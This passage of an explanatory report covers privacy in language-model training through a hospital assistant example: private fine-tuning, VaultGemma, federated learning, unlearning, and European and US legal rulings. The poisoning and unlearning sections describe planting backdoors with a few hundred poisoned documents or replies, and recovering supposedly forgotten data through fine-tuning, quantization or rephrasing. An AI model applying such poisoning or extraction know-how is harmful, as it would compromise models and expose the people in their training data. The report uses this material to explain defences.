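Chua and colleagues measured how much the privacy guarantee worsened the performance of a small GPT-2 model. They protected each sender in a set of emails from the energy company Enron, and each book in a collection of book summaries. The table shows the model's perplexity on test data with the second method. Lower perplexity is better.

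| Guarantee for the whole sender or book | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| ε = 8 | 29.9 | 27.0 |
| ε = 1 | 34.0 | 27.4 |

Most of the loss comes from having any guarantee at all. Tightening it from ε = 8 to ε = 1 adds much less, so a developer who has accepted the noise at ε = 8 may have little reason not to tighten it further. The hospital's data is probably more like the emails than the summaries, and the hospital has only 10,000 patients. If each batch contains 1,000 of them, each patient takes part in about a tenth of the steps, so choosing batches at random adds little protection.

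A guarantee for patients still leaves some people out. A nurse who wrote 2,000 of the replies contributed to many patients' records, so the guarantee doesn't cover her as one person. If three sisters each write about their father's dementia, removing one sister's records still leaves two accounts of him. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that limiting contributions is more complicated when one example belongs to several people. The hospital could treat a family as one unit if it knows who is related, but often it won't know.

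### What private fine-tuning costs in accuracy

Perplexity can make private training look better than it is. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with and without differential privacy on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 355 articles on science and AI, chosen because they were newer than the model's pretraining data. The fine-tuned models then wrote articles on those 355 topics, and another model checked each claim against the real article. The private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but made more false claims.

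For articles about AI products, 37.7% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning on the articles, the model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 apparently taught it none of these facts. People who checked a small sample found a larger gap. Among the better articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

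Differential privacy is meant to stop a model from learning a fact that appears in only one record. A model that hasn't learned the fact still predicts something in its place. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added for privacy spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, some of them false. A fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it, but the model retained facts from pretraining.

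The hospital can work around some of this by having software add the clinic's opening hours and its rules on repeat prescriptions to the prompt each time the assistant drafts a reply, so the assistant doesn't need to learn them from patients' messages. Private fine-tuning then has to teach only the tone and structure of a good answer, which thousands of messages share. Nurses should still compare drafts from a private and an ordinary version, checking for invented facts as well as clumsy writing.

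*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) raises a different objection to DP-SGD. DP-SGD protects against someone who has the model's parameters, but most users of a deployed model see only its answers, so the developer accepts DP-SGD's drawbacks to prevent an attack that the deployment doesn't allow. This objection is fair for a company that can keep its parameters secret. But the hospital's threat model includes a thief who copies the model's files, so the hospital should be reluctant to give up that protection.

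Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If the base model memorized someone's address during pretraining, the noise added during fine-tuning doesn't remove it. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on its private model, warns that calling a model fine-tuned this way "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Synthetic messages with a guarantee

The hospital can use a private model to write invented messages instead of releasing the model itself. It fine-tunes a model on the real messages with DP-SGD, has that model write 50,000 new exchanges, and trains the assistant on those by ordinary methods. By post-processing invariance, the assistant has the same guarantee as the model that wrote the exchanges. *DP-OPD* describes an earlier method that works this way, in which a private "teacher" model writes the training text for a model about a tenth of its size.

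Nurses can read and correct the invented messages, which they can't do with a model. The hospital can also give the messages to a contractor, test several base models on them or keep them for years without weakening the privacy guarantee. Editing the real messages with a language model, as the hospital considered earlier, provides no such guarantee, because each edited message still depends heavily on one patient's words.

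The hospital has to keep the real messages out of every later step. If a nurse compares the invented messages with real ones and keeps the closest matches, her choices carry information about patients that the privacy accounting doesn't include. The invented text also inherits the private model's faults, including false claims, and a second model trained on it may repeat them with more confidence. Noise makes rare patterns hard to learn, so few of the invented messages will resemble the urgent one from the man with chest pain, and clinicians would still have to write messages like his.

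### Checking that the code keeps the promise

A small coding mistake can break the guarantee without causing an error message. A programmer might clip the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, or calculate the privacy loss as if batches were sampled at random when the program goes through a shuffled list in order. The model still trains normally, perhaps to a higher accuracy than it would with correct code, and the software still reports the intended privacy loss, such as ε = 2.

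Canaries can expose such mistakes. Because differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, an attack that works too well proves that the claimed ε is wrong. Rearranging the earlier inequality, and ignoring δ, gives:

ε ≥ ln(share of members identified ÷ false-alarm rate)

Suppose the hospital trains 1,000 copies of a tiny model with the code it plans to use, and includes one invented patient in the training data for 500 of them. It then tests every copy for signs that it was trained on her record. If the test detects her in 150 of the 500 copies that were trained on her record and falsely detects her in 5 of the others, the ratio is 30 and ε appears to be 3.4. Allowing for chance, ε is still at least 2.4, so a program that reports ε = 2 has a fault. Tiny models are enough because the test is for errors in the code, but their training should use the same batch sampling and clipping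 as the real run.

An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot confirm it, since a better attack might have found more leakage. The hospital can reduce the risk of a false guarantee by using code that specialists maintain. One example is Google's JAX-Privacy library, which supplied the clipping and noise for VaultGemma. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) demonstrates the library on private fine-tuning.

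A patient or regulator also can't see whether the hospital ran the private program at all. Cryptographic proofs could settle this, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that they can make training more than 1,000 times slower even for a model with 10 million parameters. It instead proposes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that produce signed evidence of which program ran inside them. They slow training only modestly. The evidence would be of little use if the approved program had a clipping error, so outsiders would need to read the code too.

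### VaultGemma and the trouble with web data

VaultGemma is the main test of whether developers can extend the guarantee to pretraining. Google released it in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters, an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. No larger model of this kind seems to have appeared since, and Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

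Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier Gemma model. Training ran for 100,000 steps of half a million sequences each, the equivalent of about 53 trillion tokens, which is a very large amount for a model this small. The scores below are percentages, and the comparison models had no privacy guarantee.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
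|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares the result to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Trivia performance shows the largest proportional drop, as one would expect if noise mostly removes facts that few documents mention.

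The guarantee applies separately to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, even when two sequences contain the same text. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. By the rule for several records, text that appears in seven sequences has an ε of up to 14.

The main objection to private pretraining is that the mathematical guarantee protects one record, while a person's information on the web can be spread across many. Somebody's home address may appear in an old directory, a court filing and a dozen copies of each, and developers have no list that would let them group these records by person. A small ε per sequence could therefore guarantee very little privacy for the people in the data.

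Diwan, Wang and Alabi show in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that repetition matters in practice. Google had given VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no memorization. Diwan and colleagues instead chose 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 10.7% for a Llama model of about VaultGemma's size.

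The two results are compatible because Google's random samples were mostly text that appears once. Both are also consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee, which never covered repeated text as a single unit. The 7.6% may also overstate memorization. Diwan and colleagues had no access to the training data and ran no comparison with similar unseen passages, so some of the completions could be ordinary prediction. However, one completion was the second half of a long cryptographic hash, which ordinary prediction can't produce.

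Defenders of private pretraining can point out that text repeated in many places, such as famous quotations and software licenses, is often not secret. But some of it is, and the scan of Common Crawl described earlier found one working access key 57,029 times. A better answer is to remove duplicates before training, so that each passage is closer to being one record. This would help with exact copies, but not with ten pages that state the same address in different words. Developers could also apply the guarantee to a whole website or author, but this would require more noise and still not cover people mentioned on several sites.

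The guarantee still has value because it weakens gradually as copies accumulate. A person whose diagnosis appears in a single forum post gets its full benefit, and she may need it most. The objection is also much weaker for the hospital, because it knows which patient wrote each message.

### Why keeping data on devices isn't enough

In federated learning, many devices or organizations train one model together without sharing their data. Each one computes an update from its own records and sends only that update to a central server. This might appeal to the hospital group, since each hospital could keep its messages on its own computers. But the server can sometimes reconstruct the data from the update.

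Take one layer of a model that receives the inputs 3, 0 and 5 from a record. Training computes an error for each of the layer's outputs, say 0.2 and −0.1, and the gradient for each connection is the input multiplied by the error:

| | Error 0.2 | Error −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Both columns are multiples of the original inputs, so anyone who sees the gradient knows the inputs were in the ratio 3 to 0 to 5. Many layers also add a number called a bias to each output. The gradient for the bias is the error itself, so dividing a column by the matching bias gradient gives the inputs exactly. In a language model, the first layer has a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the gradient for these rows can show which words a message contained. Averaging over many messages makes this harder, but a server that receives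 an update from one device with few messages may be able to recover much of their content.

In the older system for Google's keyboard app, Gboard, phones sent gradients to a server that Google treated as untrusted. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google therefore added secure aggregation and noise for differential privacy. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates. The finished model could still memorize what somebody typed, and the noise protects against that.

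In the new system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of keeping it on the device. Only programs inside trusted execution environments can get the keys. Google has to publish each program's code before phones will send data for it, so outsiders can check that the program adds noise. Once the data is uploaded, the server can decide when to use each phone's data. In one comparison, this meant a phone took part three times instead of as many as eight, so less noise was needed to hide each phone's data.

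In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model trained this way matched the existing one on typing speed with a privacy budget one-third the size. Google states this budget in zCDP rather than ε. With a δ of one in ten billion, a standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 instead of 8.3, a smaller improvement than the threefold reduction in zCDP suggests. Google has so far used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that someone who watches the hardware closely may learn things the encryption should hide.

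### Why the guarantee doesn't stop poisoning

Differential privacy limits the effect of any single training record, including one planted by an attacker. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of recommending a certain pharmacy whenever a message names a certain drug. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million.

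The limit weakens with each additional record an attacker controls. Under the rule for several records, five records raise the ceiling to about 2%, and with seven the formula no longer rules out any outcome. For the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments described earlier, kε is 500, and the factor e^500 has 218 digits. To keep the factor for 250 documents to 7.4, a developer would need an ε of 0.008 per document, which is far stricter than any guarantee in the studies above.

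Clipping and noise may still weaken such an attack, but the privacy guarantee does not ensure that they will. Private training limits what a model learns from any one record, but the model can still learn patterns that many records share, including a trigger that an attacker repeats in 250 documents.

Making the guarantee cover whole patients helps the hospital more here than a smaller ε would. Someone who floods the dataset from one account then counts as one patient, whether the account sent five messages or 500. But the contractor who prepares the files can alter replies to hundreds of patients, so the hospital still needs to compare the edited files with the originals.

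## Removing data from a trained model

Eight months after the assistant goes into use, Marta Keller withdraws her consent and asks the hospital to delete her data. The hospital looks up her code, finds her five messages and deletes them from the training files. The assistant drafts replies exactly as before, because the deletion didn't change its parameters, which are stored in a separate file.

A developer may also need to remove data from a model because a court or regulator finds that it had no right to train on that data, which may include millions of records. The same need can arise when someone discovers that the training data was poisoned. In that case, the developer wants to remove a behavior and may not know which records caused it.

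Nobody can simply subtract Marta's messages from the parameters. Each training step starts where the previous one ended, so a message in the tenth batch slightly changed every later adjustment. Ordinary training software also does not record which message changed which parameter.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data. The strict definition compares the result with retraining. If M is the training procedure, D the dataset, r the records to remove and U the unlearning procedure, then for every set S of possible models:

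Pr[U(M(D), r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D without r) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the result is indistinguishable from a model trained without r. This definition closely resembles differential privacy. A hospital that trained with ε = 2 per patient already meets it for Marta at that ε without doing anything more. For 30 patients who leave together, the limit loosens to ε = 60, which is too loose to be useful.

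### What each option costs and proves

| Option | Method | Cost | What the developer can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Train again without the data, starting from a model that never saw it | A whole training run | The data had no effect, if the training records are honest |
| Partial retraining | Train on separate parts from the start, and retrain only the parts that held the data | A fraction of a run if few parts are affected | The same, as long as the parts share nothing learned from the data |
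| Approximate unlearning | Adjust the finished model | Usually much less than retraining | Certain tests no longer find the data |
| Blocking outputs | Check each answer and stop those that contain the data | Very little | The filter stops the answers that testers tried |

Full retraining is cheap for the hospital. At about 150 tokens for each message and reply, three passes over the dataset total about 22 million tokens, which should take an hour or two on one modern graphics card. A publisher that trained a base model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens would have to process more than 600,000 times as much text. The hospital will probably spend more on checking the new model than on training it, because it must repeat the behavior and memorization tests for every version.

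The hospital also has to delete the old model, its backups and the small adapters it made for its membership test, about half of which were trained on Marta's messages. If it had published the model, it couldn't recall the copies that people had downloaded.

A filter is useful while the hospital prepares the new version. But the filter has to recognize Marta's phone number to block it, so the hospital would still be keeping part of what she asked it to delete. The filter also doesn't protect against a thief who copies the model's files.

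### Twenty separately trained parts

Partial retraining is more useful to developers who can't retrain from scratch. The best-known version is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Suppose the hospital divides its messages into 20 parts and trains one adapter on each. To write a draft, its software averages the 20 adapters' probabilities for every next token. Averaging avoids the problem of voting on whole replies, but each draft takes about 20 times as much computing as it would with one adapter.

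If the hospital scatters the messages at random, the average number of parts that hold at least one of *k* messages is:

20 × (1 − (19/20)^k)

Marta's five messages would affect 4.5 parts on average, so fulfilling her request would mean repeating almost a quarter of the training. If the hospital kept each patient's messages in the same part, it would have to retrain only that part.

This advantage shrinks when many people request deletion. If 30 patients do so in the same month, the hospital has to retrain about 16 of the 20 parts even with the second design, according to the formula with *k* = 30. That is about 80% of a full run. Retraining separately for each request would take even more computation, 30 × 5% = 150% of a full run. The GDPR generally gives an organization a month to act on a request, so the hospital can handle requests in batches.

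With 200 parts, 30 departures would affect only about 28 of the parts, or 14%. But each adapter would learn from 250 messages, which may be too few. The hospital would do better to retrain everything once a month.

### What comes back after approximate unlearning

The simplest way to adjust a finished model is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the text to be forgotten:

new parameters = old parameters + η × gradient of the loss on that text

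Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the data to be removed by adding the gradient in steps of size η, whereas ordinary training subtracts it to lower the loss. The loss has no upper limit, so too many steps ruin the model. Most methods therefore also train the model on text it should retain.

In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters that had learned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods partly reduced the models' recitation and knowledge of the text, but they often made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly when removal requests were repeated. Only one avoided serious leaks about what had been in the training data. A method can leak this information by overcorrecting. If the model's loss on Marta's message becomes much higher than on messages it never saw, the difference suggests that she was a patient.

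Information can also return after a model appears to have forgotten it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rounding an unlearned model's parameters to four bits, a common way to fit a model onto a smaller computer, raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge still in the model from 21% to 83%. Unlearning had changed many parameters so little that rounding erased the changes.

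Rephrasing a question or reading the model's intermediate calculations can also recover a deleted fact. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil and colleagues used these methods to recover deleted facts up to 38% of the time. The outsider in the hospital's threat model could try rephrasing. Fine-tuning and rounding require the model's files, so they are a risk when someone steals the model or publishes its weights.

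In 2025, Bruce W. Lee and colleagues introduced a more durable method. They trained a partly reset copy of a model to imitate the unlearned one, so that the copy learned its behavior without most of the knowledge still hidden in it. At best, this resisted relearning as well as full retraining on filtered data did, using 60–80% of the compute. That saving matters to a large developer, but approximate methods seem to offer deletion with almost no compute. In the policy paper *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) is otherwise relaxed about memorization but still calls unlearning technically immature.

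The best way to check whether unlearning has removed the data's influence is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. But if a hospital has already retrained the model to make this comparison, it can use the retrained model instead of the unlearned one.

### Poison that nobody has fully identified

Someone removing poisoned training data usually has an incomplete list of the bad records. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, studied this problem in models that summarize documents. Their attacker altered summaries in the fine-tuning data to reverse the tone, insert abuse, change facts or add demographic bias. The poison needed no trigger, so it affected the model's summaries of ordinary documents.

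Their defense first estimates each training example's influence, meaning how much the loss on clean validation documents would change if that example counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient on the validation example)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient on the training example)

H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Computing its inverse exactly is impossible for a large model, so the method approximates it. The method then ranks the examples by influence, checks the most influential ones for signs of poisoning, such as a cheerful document with a bitter summary, and applies gradient ascent to the suspect examples.

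Between 85% and 92% of the examples the detection method flagged were poisoned. Unlearning the flagged examples recovered 85.3% of the original behavior on average, and 78–82% when the attacker tried to avoid detection. Unlearning used a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining, and lowered a standard score for summary quality by less than 0.6%. The poisoned models had also started copying sentences instead of rewording them, and unlearning reversed 94–96% of that change.

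These results are good for imperfect detection, but some of the damage remains. The detection rate measures precision, so it doesn't show how much poison the method missed. A backdoor would be harder to find this way, because if no validation document contains the trigger, the examples that planted it may have little influence on the loss.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2024) found that most unlearning methods fail to remove the effects of manipulated data unless the developer has identified most of it. Even full retraining without the identified data fails, because the model relearns the behavior from the manipulated data that remains. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods against several kinds of data poisoning in image classifiers and language models, and found that none reliably removed the effects.

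Suppose the hospital's contractor altered 400 replies and the nurses find 300 of them. The remaining 100 are more than the 50 to 90 that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before retraining, the hospital should discard everything the contractor edited, not just the 300 replies, and have somebody else prepare the data again from the original messages in the clinic's own system. Where it can't do that, it can train the model directly against the known behavior, which greatly weakened backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

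### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

Whether Marta's right to deletion reaches the model depends on whether the model holds personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB advises national authorities to decide this case by case. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data, such as one that imitates somebody's voice, can't be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the data:

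- that somebody could extract personal data about them directly from the model;
- that somebody could obtain such data by questioning it, intentionally or not.

Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. An internal model may therefore face a lighter test than one that anybody can download. The opinion sets no numerical threshold. It calls for evidence about the choice of data, the training method and the results of attacks, and mentions differential privacy as an important technique. Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attack tested. If the authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

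The hospital's assistant would probably fail the standard. The membership attack in the example audit correctly identified 50 patients, and the standard applies to each person, so a low average risk is not enough to meet it. The hospital should assume that a deletion request covers the model as well as the files.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite position in July 2024, five months before the opinion. It argued that language models don't store personal data, so storing a model doesn't count as processing personal data, and that people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Under that view, Marta could object to a draft that contained her number but couldn't demand a new model.

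#### After unlawful training

The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and a developer that offers to retrain the model may avoid a harsher one.

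The effect of unlawful training on later uses depends on who deploys the model and whether it still contains personal data. If the developer itself deploys a model that retains personal data, the unlawful training counts against it when an authority weighs its legitimate interest. If another organization deploys the model, it has to check for itself, for example, whether the data came from a breach or whether a court has ruled against the developer. The hospital should therefore make these checks on its base model before downloading it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, although an authority can still punish the original training. The test for anonymity is therefore especially important, because a company that broke the law could keep its product by passing it.

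### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models without deciding whether the models contained anyone's data. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected about children under 13 without proper parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar condition in 2023 for models based on images of shoppers.

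All three were settlements, and none concerned a large language model. The FTC reasoned that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, and this reasoning applies even if nobody can extract a record from the model. But a company that has to delete data doesn't always have to delete the model trained on it. When Anthropic settled with book authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated book files but not its models.

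### Memorized songs in court

Copyright law raises a similar question, since copying a work usually requires permission. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of song lyrics by nine German authors when given simple requests. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected a claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors had violated their personality rights.

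In its published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I reasoned that a court can establish memorization by comparing the original with what the model produces from a simple prompt. It considered the memorized text a copy in the legal sense because the model holds it in a fixed physical form and people can perceive it indirectly, through the chatbot.

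The Munich Regional Court recognized that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but it still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests complying through filters, internal rules, licenses and retraining. Filters can stop the chatbot from reciting lyrics, but if the model itself is a copy, they don't remove that copy. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* notes that the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

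The same regional court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case about the music generator Suno. The court ordered the company to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. An output filter would probably not satisfy this order, because the works would remain in the parameters. The operative part of the judgment by LG München I (2026) allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

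GEMA gathered its evidence in that case by entering identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documenting the closest matches, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Even an output with a 1% chance per attempt has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 176 attempts. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results, but the court found the prompts simple and open-ended and blamed the model's data and design. This judgment isn't final either.

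In November 2025, the English High Court reached a different result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It found no memorization in the image model at issue and held that the model was not an infringing copy. Getty's appeal was due to begin in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The rulings concern different models and different evidence, so they don't contradict each other on every point.

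The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, and Google's chatbot Gemini. In Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the court's adviser recommends that it not answer the questions about training, but gives partly provisional views on them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there is no evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of them.

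### Whether a model "contains" its training data

Stout argues that a language model doesn't contain personal data, at least not as a database does. It has no table in which anyone could look up a person such as Marta Keller, and most of its output is new text. In an early study of GPT-2, researchers confirmed only 604 memorized passages among more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. A private detail that appeared once on the web is unlikely to appear in a model's output at all. Stout therefore concludes that the law should focus on what a model discloses.

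The 0.1% estimate is too low, because those researchers checked only 1,800 selected outputs by hand. A third of these were memorized, and nobody knows how many of the others were. The argument about one-off details is also weaker when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly, as the hospital's is.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a critique of the OpenAI ruling, argues that a model's ability to produce a 25-word chorus doesn't prove that it stores the song, since memorization arises from many parameters that also serve general language skills. The paper also cites the storage limit that Morris and colleagues measured, but a few song lyrics would easily fit within that limit.

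The Munich court compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. These formats discard part of the original and store the rest as numbers that look nothing like it, yet people don't doubt that an MP3 file contains a song. The comparison answers the objection that a model holds only numbers. It doesn't fit every case, because an MP3 player produces the same song each time, while a model may need a particular prompt and thousands of attempts to reproduce training data.

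Part of the disagreement is legal rather than technical. Stout writes mainly about US privacy statutes, which generally impose liability for disclosure, misuse or access. The GDPR also covers storage, and the EDPB counts information that can only be inferred. Membership inference therefore matters under the GDPR, but it would not help a songwriter prove that a model had copied a chorus.

Whether a model has kept personal data is better judged one record at a time. If the assistant gives Marta's phone number a far higher probability than a model trained without her messages does, it has kept something about her, however its parameters encode it. If the two models can't be told apart, there is nothing left to delete. The hospital can measure the difference with the controls from its memorization audit, or avoid the question by retraining the model without her messages.
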